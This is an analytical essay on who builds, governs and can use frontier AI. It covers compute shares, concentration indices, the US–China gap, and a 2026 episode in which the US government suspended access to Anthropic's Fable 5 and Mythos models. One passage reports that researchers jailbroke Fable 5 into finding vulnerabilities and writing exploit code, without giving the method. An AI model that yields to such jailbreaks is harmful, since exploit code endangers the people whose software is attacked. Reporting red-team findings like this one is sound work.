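# Who Can Build Frontier AI, Who Decides How It Is Used, and Who Can Use It

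## What do capability, decision authority and access mean?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. Power over it has three parts: the ability to build such systems (capability), the power to decide what they do and who can use them (decision authority, or "authority"), and permission to use them (access). One actor can hold all three, but different actors often hold different parts. Each part can be held by a few actors or by many.

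For example, the American AI company Anthropic trained a model called Claude Fable 5 and opened it to customers. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic had the capability, and the government had authority over who could use the model. A hospital outside the United States that used the model would have had access until the government took it away, with no ability to build a replacement and no say in the order. Such a customer is plausible, because ten days before the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had announced access to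 another model, Claude Mythos Preview, for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, some of them in healthcare.

### Capability

Capability is the ability to build and run frontier AI. It depends on chips, the data centres that house them, skilled staff, the methods those staff know, and trained models. A trained model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. Making its successor is harder because that also takes skilled staff and their methods, which a thief who copied the weights would still lack.

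*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) traces the strength of large technology companies to their training data, computing infrastructure and commercial means of putting a system into use. AI researchers also use "capability" for what a model can do, such as write software or find security flaws, but that is better called model performance. A hospital, for example, can use a very high-performing model without having any capability itself.

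### Decision authority

Decision authority is the power to decide what a model is trained to do, when its developer releases it, what people may use it for, and who may use it. Different parties can make these decisions. In the June case, Anthropic decided how to train Fable 5 and when to launch it, and the government then overruled the company on who could use it.

Formal authority can also differ from effective authority. Formal authority is what rules such as a statute, a treaty or a company's charter grant, and effective authority is what its holder can enforce. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Meta limited the weights of its language model LLaMA to academic researchers and others whom it approved one by one. A week later someone leaked the weights, and anyone could download them. Meta still had the right to choose LLaMA's users, but it could no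 longer enforce its choice.

A company can also control how its model is used without any law giving it that role. If it keeps the model on servers it controls, it can turn away any user or change the rules overnight. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) calls this power "de facto". Governments can make use of it too. The order of 12 June took effect at once because Anthropic could switch the models off. If the weights had been on thousands of private machines, the same order would have had very little effect.

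### Access

Access means being able to use a model, on stated terms, without necessarily having built it or having a say over it. The terms vary a great deal. Solaiman sets out six levels, drawn from generative AI systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system, or even outside one part of the developer;
- gradual or staged release, as when OpenAI put out its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019;
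- hosted access, where people type into a model that runs on the developer's servers;
- access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's own software call the model and sometimes adapt it;
- downloadable, where users receive the model itself;
- fully open, where they also receive the training data and every other component.

A developer can make most of these either public or "gated", meaning that it selects the users. Project Glasswing is gated, so each organisation has to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Price also limits access, since companies usually charge for their stronger tools.

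For questions of power, the most important division on this scale is between hosted or API access and downloading. Shevlane explains that a model is both a tool that people can use and information that they can copy. Structured access, which Shevlane's chapter recommends, means letting people use the tool without giving them the information. The developer can then control use through software, such as a filter on the model's outputs, and through procedures. For its GPT-3 models, OpenAI allowed some uses (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam) and judged a third group case by case (social media posts). It could also watch for violations and block the violators.

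None of this works well once users have their own copy. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw access afterwards. Releasing the weights also gives some capability to those who can use them, but Solaiman points out that ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to run large and powerful models. A small clinic might be free to download a frontier model but still depend on someone else's data centre to run it.

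### The joint project, the race and the single winner

How capability, decision authority and access are distributed matters most for systems more powerful than today's, above all for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful mental work that people can do. The world might reach AGI in several ways.

A joint project is an AGI project that several governments sponsor and oversee. If its members also agree that no one else will train frontier models, it becomes a joint monopoly. All the capability then belongs to a single project, but many governments could share authority over it, depending on the voting rules. The host state is the member whose territory holds much of the project's chips and staff. Its formal authority might be only one vote among many, but its effective authority could be much larger because its police and army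 can reach the data centres.

A race is competition between separate companies or states to build AGI first. Capability is then spread across several builders, and so is authority, in that no builder decides for the others. But very few people may make the decisions within each one. Seger and colleagues also report the concern that such competition rewards reckless choices by the leading companies.

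A race can end with a single winner, which is one national lab, public or private, whose lead is so large that no rival can check it. A single winner and a joint monopoly are alike in capability, since each has only one builder, but they differ in who can give that builder orders. If the winner is a private company, its government may have formal authority over it, as the US government did over Anthropic in June 2026. It is less clear that a government could enforce its orders against a company so far ahead of everyone else.

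### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Seger and colleagues drew much of this distinction when they identified four meanings of "democratising AI", a phrase that AI companies like to use about themselves. Democratising the use of AI means making it easier for many people to use, as when Stability AI promised that its image generator would let billions of people make art. Democratising development means helping more people design and build AI. Their example is BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, which more than 1,000 volunteers developed over a year with French government money. Democratising profits means spreading the wealth that AI brings to its owners. Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about "if, how, and by whom" AI is used, developed and shared.

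Of the categories used by Seger and colleagues, use corresponds to access, governance to decision authority, and development roughly to capability. Development includes shared model weights, grants of computing time, training courses and "no-code" tools that let people build applications without programming. Computing time and courses add to capability, but no-code tools are closer to access because people who build with them still rely on the owner of the underlying model.

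Profits have no counterpart among the three, and there is a good reason to treat them separately: money can move while everything else stays put. A state could tax a single builder heavily and pay every citizen a basic income, and that builder would go on building, deciding and turning users away exactly as before. Benefits other than money behave in the same way. Seger and colleagues consider an AI tool for discovering drugs, which a malicious user could turn to finding new toxins. A small number of pharmaceutical researchers could use it in a controlled setting, and anyone who needed the resulting medicines could have them. Access would be narrow and the benefit wide. (Profits do buy chips and hire staff, so over the years a question about money can turn into one about capability.)

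Seger and colleagues rank governance above the other three meanings, which are about making something more available. Wider availability can do good or harm, and they consider it desirable only if the people it affects want it. A public with a real say might vote to restrict a dangerous model, in which case sharing authority more widely would reduce access. This ranking assumes that there is a fair way to find out what people want, which is hard across borders. They concede that existing democratic institutions can decide only matters within the borders of democratic societies, and that participants in public consultations tend to be self-selected. They suggest an assembly drawn by lot from the affected population, which could be the population of the world. Meta has run something close to this on a near-global scale, but a company that convenes an assembly can usually ignore its conclusions.

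### Freedoms and powers

Shevlane discusses a drawback of structured access, which is that it concentrates power in the developers who control access. Drawing on a distinction from legal theory, Shevlane denies that open release would spread that power more widely.

Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, separated several relations that lawyers had been calling "rights". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* explains the four positions, each of which comes with a matching position in somebody else:

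- A claim matches a duty. If a painter has contracted to paint my house, I have a claim and the painter has a duty to me.
- A privilege, also called a liberty or freedom, matches the absence of a claim. I may walk down a public street, and nobody has a claim that I should not.
- A power matches a liability. Parliament can enact laws that bind citizens, and citizens are liable to have their duties changed in this way.
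- An immunity matches a disability. A judge is immune from civil suits over rulings made in court, so the losing party is unable to bring one.

Claims and privileges concern what people must or may do, while powers and immunities concern who can change those rules. Our imaginary hospital had a privilege to use Fable 5 and perhaps a contractual claim to the service. The government had a power, and the hospital was subject to it.

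Shevlane argues that when a developer releases a model openly, each user gains the freedom to use it as they like but no power over how anyone else uses it. If most users think that nobody should generate spam with the model, they cannot enforce that, and the developer no longer can either. The power to set common rules has largely disappeared rather than passed from the company to the public. Sharing that power, Shevlane says, requires keeping access controlled and placing it under a wider system of governance, for example by having governments or independent bodies set the standards for who gets which functions.

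I think the argument is right on its main point, but it understates what users get from an open release. A copy on a user's own machine cannot be recalled, which in practice, if not in law, resembles an immunity. An organisation that fears a foreign government may cut it off could reasonably prefer that security to a small share in a vote, though it still would not have any authority over other users.

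Shevlane's other reason for doubt is that a technology may not equalise power even when everyone has it. Handcuffs help police officers make arrests because the law permits officers to use them that way, and making handcuffs widely available would not give every buyer the power to arrest. Similarly, an employee cannot turn the company's AI surveillance system on the boss. Many AI tools may add most to the power of those who already have legal authority, data or money. Shevlane calls the analogy crude and the issue complex. The example shows that one cannot infer the distribution of power from the number of users, but it does not show that wide availability never equalises power.

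The division into capability, decision authority and access combines Seger and colleagues' distinction between availability and governance with Shevlane's distinction between using a tool and being able to reproduce it. Solaiman's levels supply the detail on access, and the difference between access and authority is based on Hohfeld's concepts of freedom and power. Seger and colleagues, Shevlane and Solaiman do not use exactly these three categories. The closest match is a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which Seger and colleagues quote, about sharing the "benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI", which has benefits in place of capability.

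### Combinations, and what to count

The three parts can combine in many ways. These are some of the simpler ones:

| Who can build | Who decides | Who can use it | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | Several governments together | Whomever the governments admit | Joint monopoly |
| One national lab | That lab or its government | Whomever it admits | Single winner |
| Several companies or states | Each builder, for its own models | Whomever each builder admits | Race |
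| Several companies | One regulator for all of them | Whoever meets the regulator's terms | Race under common rules |
| One developer | Nobody, once the weights are out | Anyone with enough chips | Open-weight release |

The column on use is the least certain, because the number of parties that control a model doesn't determine how many people can use it. A single winner might sell its model to the whole world, and a joint monopoly of thirty governments might let only officials use its model.

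Any statement that power is concentrated must also specify whether it counts people, companies or states. Suppose three companies in one country train all the frontier models, and each chief executive has the final say. Capability then has three holders if we count companies, but one if we count states. Decision authority belongs to the three chief executives and to no one else in the country. A joint project of ten governments divides authority among ten states, but if each government leaves the decisions to one minister, only ten people hold it.

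The same problem affects access. The June order restricted access by nationality, and Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, so a count by company would have included people whom the order shut out. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing reached about 200 organisations in total. That is a tiny number of users for a frontier model. Yet Anthropic estimates that for most of these organisations, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Nearly all of those people have an interest in how the model is used but no access to it.

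## Who can build frontier AI today?

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the world's strongest AI models. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) noted in June that the three had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Despite its name, the index measures performance rather than capability, combining results from many tests into one scale.

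The best single indicator of capability is computing power. The research group Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents: one unit is the peak speed of one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% |
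| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0% |

Some of these figures are rough. OpenAI publishes the electrical power of its data centres, but Google and Meta do not reveal how they divide their chips between their AI labs and their other businesses. DeepMind's figure could be from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

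Between three and eleven companies can build frontier AI today, depending on how strict the definition is. Three are at the frontier, and Meta and SpaceXAI have enough chips to compete with them. The broadest count also includes China's six leading AI firms.

### The gap between the United States and China

Most estimates put the leading Chinese models four to nine months behind the American ones. In October, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the gap at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*. A Mozilla report, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, estimates a four-month gap for Chinese models that anyone can download.

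Other analysts compare test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6% behind US models in June, after averaging 10% to 15% behind over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3%, according to the state-owned newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Percentages like these are hard to convert into a time lag, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. Both figures also predate Claude Fable 5.2.

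The gap in computing power is much larger. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

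Smuggling makes China's total computing power uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of roughly 2 million, slightly more than OpenAI alone was using.

Efficiency partly explains how Chinese labs can be only months behind with so few chips. US federal agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American ones, though analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, that this was not the only explanation. If the accusation is true, some of the Chinese labs' progress depends on having American models to learn from, so they would find it harder to take the lead than to keep up.

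*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is computing power, which it puts at nine times China's, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. It can also put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces. On this view, a six-month American lead could grow even if Chinese researchers are just as good.

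### The layers beneath a model

A frontier model depends on a long chain of suppliers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* starts the chain with raw materials and energy, so it includes even gas turbine makers. The tightest bottlenecks are slightly further along, in chip manufacturing.

**Chipmaking machines.** Chip factories print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that do this.

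**Fabrication.** Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the advanced wafers for nearly all leading AI chips and does most of the packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that company leaders consistently name chip manufacturing as the main limit on growth. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said, "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption." The third main component in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, high-bandwidth memory, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

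**Chip design.** Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Google has the strongest alternative, its own TPU chips, which it develops with the American company Broadcom. Huawei leads in China, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

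**Data centres.** Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own about 71% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone owns about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that China has three of the 60 largest AI data centres.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the hardware they use, sometimes from direct competitors, as Anthropic does from Google and SpaceX. If a supplier refused to renew a contract, the developer could lose much of its capability even if it kept its models and staff.

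**Staff.** According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, but the United States attracts the most talented ones. Wang adds that Chinese researchers move there for the chips and the colleagues as well as the pay. Access to chips therefore helps a country attract researchers.

**Methods** are the hardest layer for one company to keep to itself, because people take ideas with them when they change jobs and rivals can study a finished model. Good methods can also replace some computing power. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches SpaceXAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, or weights.

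ASML and TSMC are suppliers with few substitutes. Either could stop most other companies from training frontier models, though neither trains them itself. A government that controlled their exports could do the same.

### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, square each holder's percentage share and add the results:

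HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A single builder with a 100% share scores 100² = 10,000. Four builders with equal shares score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large builders extra weight, so the index rises when a large builder takes business from a small one, even if the number of builders stays the same. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal builders that would produce that score.

The score also depends on what counts as one holder. Suppose three of the four equal builders are in the same country. By company the score is still 2,500, but by country the shares are 75% and 25%, so the score is 75² + 25² = 6,250.

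Real data show the same effect:

| What is divided | Counted by | HHI | Equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the five American developers | Developer | about 2,220 | 4.5 |
| The same computing power | Country | 10,000 | 1 |
| World computing power acquired since 2022 | Country | 5,280 to 5,610 | 1.8 to 1.9 |

Putting DeepMind at the top of its range raises the first score only to about 2,450, and putting it at the bottom leaves the score almost unchanged. The last row is a range because the 18% of computing power outside the United States and China could be in one country or spread over many.

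The choice of total matters more. The first row treats the five developers as the whole market, but they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest ran smaller developers' models, the systems that choose social media posts and advertisements, and other work. If shares are calculated from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then in operation, the five together contribute only about 325 points to the index. This lower figure is misleading for frontier AI, though, because chips used to rank Instagram posts don't make their owner a rival to OpenAI unless the owner moves them to training.

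No single score covers the whole supply chain either. If TSMC makes 95% of advanced AI chips, fabrication scores above 9,000 no matter how many companies train models on them.

### Models kept in-house

Comparisons of public models can make the leading developers look weaker than they are. A developer can use a new model internally while testing it for release, and may never put it on general sale. For example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, so a ranking of models that anyone could buy would have left it out.

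Comparing release dates can distort the gap between countries. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January but releases it in April, and a Chinese lab finishes and releases an equally good one in July. The release dates are three months apart, but the American lab was six months ahead. If only the Chinese lab had delayed its release, the dates would have overstated the American lead.

Holding a model back matters most if it can help build its successor. Cotra argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could turn into a very large lead in model performance. The leading company could then keep its best system for itself and use it to develop advanced weapons. How likely this is depends on how much faster the research becomes. If experiments still take months because chips are scarce, rivals have time to catch up.

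Outsiders would find such a lead hard to detect. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training, which customers never see. Frontier labs have also stopped reporting how many parameters their models have, according to Stanford HAI.

### Must rising costs leave a single builder?

Many people argue that rising costs will eventually leave only one builder. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. The company with the most customers can spread that cost most widely and spend more on the next model, until its rivals can no longer keep up.

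OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. For comparison, the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Segal. Bernstein Research analysts expect the Chinese companies Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba to spend a combined $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments in 2026, the Chip Briefing newsletter's *Weekly* reports.

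There are signs of consolidation too. SpaceX, which owns one of the five large American developers, now rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and Google. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, which would still leave two builders rather than one.

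In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which concerns only Western projects, Hadshar and Davidson reply to the cost argument that economies of scale favour fewer projects but not necessarily one. If AGI revenue is more than twice the cost of training, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. They add that competition may produce enough innovation to justify paying for training twice, and that antitrust law discourages monopolies.

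The revenue argument has to account for competition, which usually lowers prices. Suppose training costs $100 billion and a monopolist would earn $250 billion. If a second company enters and total revenue falls to $180 billion, each company takes in $90 billion and loses $10 billion. For both to recover their costs, total revenue must be at least twice the training cost after prices fall. The strength of antitrust law also depends on a government's willingness to enforce it, and a government that wants a national champion might not be willing.

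So far, the evidence mostly supports Hadshar and Davidson. Anthropic had much less computing power than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but its revenue was reportedly approaching an annual rate of $45 billion by May 2026. It was reportedly spending about $6 billion a quarter on computing power, or $24 billion a year, in addition to staff and other costs. Much of a developer's computing bill pays for answering users' requests. That part grows with sales, so it gives the largest company less of an advantage than training does. The Chinese firms are further evidence that a smaller budget does not force a developer out, since the six leaders earn only about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

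*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, which differ in how much capital a competitive model requires and how interchangeable models become. Today's frontier labs do best when costs are high and models are distinctive, in which case Gahntz expects an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. Companies that supply chips and computing power do well in all four markets.

A single builder could still emerge for reasons other than cost. Hadshar and Davidson discuss two: the leading company's AI might speed up the company's research until nobody could catch up, or the US government might merge the companies for national security. They think oversight and rules on sharing models could prevent the first, and that a government could get what it needs through defence contracts instead of a merger.

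## Who decided on use and access when Washington restricted frontier models in 2026?

In the spring of 2026, the companies that built the leading American models also decided who could use them. By the end of June, the US government, which had not built a model of its own, had overruled Anthropic and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch to a handful of approved customers.

### Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own users

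In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Because attackers could use that skill to break in as easily as defenders could use it to make repairs, the company kept the model off the market and offered it only to the organisations in Project Glasswing, which use it for defensive security work. OpenAI ran a similar programme, called Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Both programmes were forms of structured access, in which the company held the capability, picked the users and set the terms.

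Anthropic could restrict only its own model, so its caution could not keep this level of performance scarce for long. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House was then considering a formal government role in vetting new models. David Sacks, a former White House "AI czar" who still advises President Trump, later blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the alarm. According to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Sacks said that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks added that there was some truth to the worry.

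### The executive order of 2 June

Trump called off a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked an earlier version of the text, PBS reports. He signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order's full text, he gave officials 60 days to design a review with three parts:

1. Several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
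2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
3. The developer and the government choose those trusted partners together.

Developers take part voluntarily. The order also states that nothing in this section authorises a mandatory licensing or "preclearance" requirement for new models.

That clause protects developers only by limiting what officials can do under that one section. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and it creates no right that a company could enforce in court. In Hohfeld's terms, Trump declined to give officials a new power but did not give developers an immunity. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

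### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

The government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, but Amodei resisted, according to a Politico story cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

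The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Export rules can apply within the country because US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, which the government had not asked it to do. Its older models stayed available.

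Anthropic had lost almost none of its capability, because it still had the weights, the computing power and the staff. The exception was the ban on its foreign employees using its best models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). If he was right, a long ban on access would eventually have reduced American capability as well.

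### The security case and its critics

The government had reason to worry about such models. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Fable 5, which the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards. Anthropic conceded that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

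A senior White House official told the New York Post, "We can't have frontier models running amok," in a story that the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. Sacks accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought the company had brought the order on itself, because a government will eventually believe a firm that keeps describing its product as a munition.

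The specific jailbreak was much weaker evidence. Anthropic ran the same exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, also found no risks beyond those other public models already posed. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action.

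The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, its researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

The letter of 12 June gave no details of the security concern, so officials may have had information they did not disclose. But on the public evidence, it is hard to see why Fable 5 had to be taken off sale while GPT-5.5 remained available.

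In its statement that evening, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It objected that this order had followed no such process. It also warned that if officials applied the same standard to every developer, new releases would essentially stop.

### Britain asks for an exemption

Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. An unnamed source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. American officials indicated they were more likely to lift the ban for the whole world than for one country, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

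Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but that work gave Britain no say in what happened afterwards.

Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called the ban a "wake-up call" and described access to frontier AI as "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The ban also conflicted with the administration's programme, begun in July 2025, to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out. Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the administration on AI, noted that it was willing to sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from using America's best models.

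The allies could lobby or use older Claude models or open-weight models instead, but they could not vote on the order or appeal it. Switching to another American company would not have solved the problem, because every American frontier developer is subject to the same government.

### Access returns in stages

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department did not mention any change for Fable 5 in its letter, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. Officials may have trusted a short list of known users more than the general public, since it would be strange to restore that model first based only on how dangerous each one was.

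The same day, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers at the government's request. O'Brien reports that the administration approved these customers. OpenAI described them more vaguely, as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The company said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay "bad news". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding company by company who got the newest models, with no law, process or oversight.

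The administration gave the wider launch of GPT-5.6 a "green light" on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public could use Fable 5 again worldwide from 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

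Only the approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter had removed the licence requirement for that model too, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving it to more partners, including foreign ones. The government thus kept some control over access in practice after giving up its formal authority.

Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, with its own staff on hand to help test them. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for government research. Bove suggests that Anthropic had a commercial motive to cooperate, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors might hesitate to buy into a company whose products the government could switch off.

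### Is the government's review really voluntary?

On 14 July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026). Officially, it is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Companies and agencies report flaws to it, and it checks them and coordinates repairs. The White House's official description (2026) does not mention choosing who can use AI models.

Three days later, CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would do that as well. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was voluntary. The Next Web and Quartz (2026) repeated the story but relied on CNBC's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it. But the June order already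 included joint selection of partners. The main point in dispute is whether a company could insist on a partner that the government had rejected.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and discussed it at the White House on 4 August with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The officials decided not to publish it. Most public information about it comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art performance that pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models. It is also unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

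During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. The limit on employees' access could affect capability more than anything else in the framework, because a month of restricted use could slow work on the next model. It would also address a gap in oversight, because most proposals for regulating AI apply only once a model is released to the public.

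Smaller developers worried that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" models from the big companies, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, objected to the secrecy, arguing that the public cannot rely on a rulebook that only technology companies have read. Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work in public. Senate Democrats called the administration's approach "unpredictable", according to Gioino (2026) in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*.

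The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also calls the system licensing in all but name. It accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it worries that outsiders could not detect an abuse. It imagines officials secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

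The White House is right that the review is formally voluntary, since the order sets no penalty for staying out. But any developer deciding whether to take part knows what happened to Anthropic in June. The Commerce Department could send another letter, and a company that depends on worldwide sales would have to obey it immediately. Refusing a request is therefore risky even if officials never threaten anyone. The size of that risk is uncertain because no frontier developer is known to have refused the August framework.

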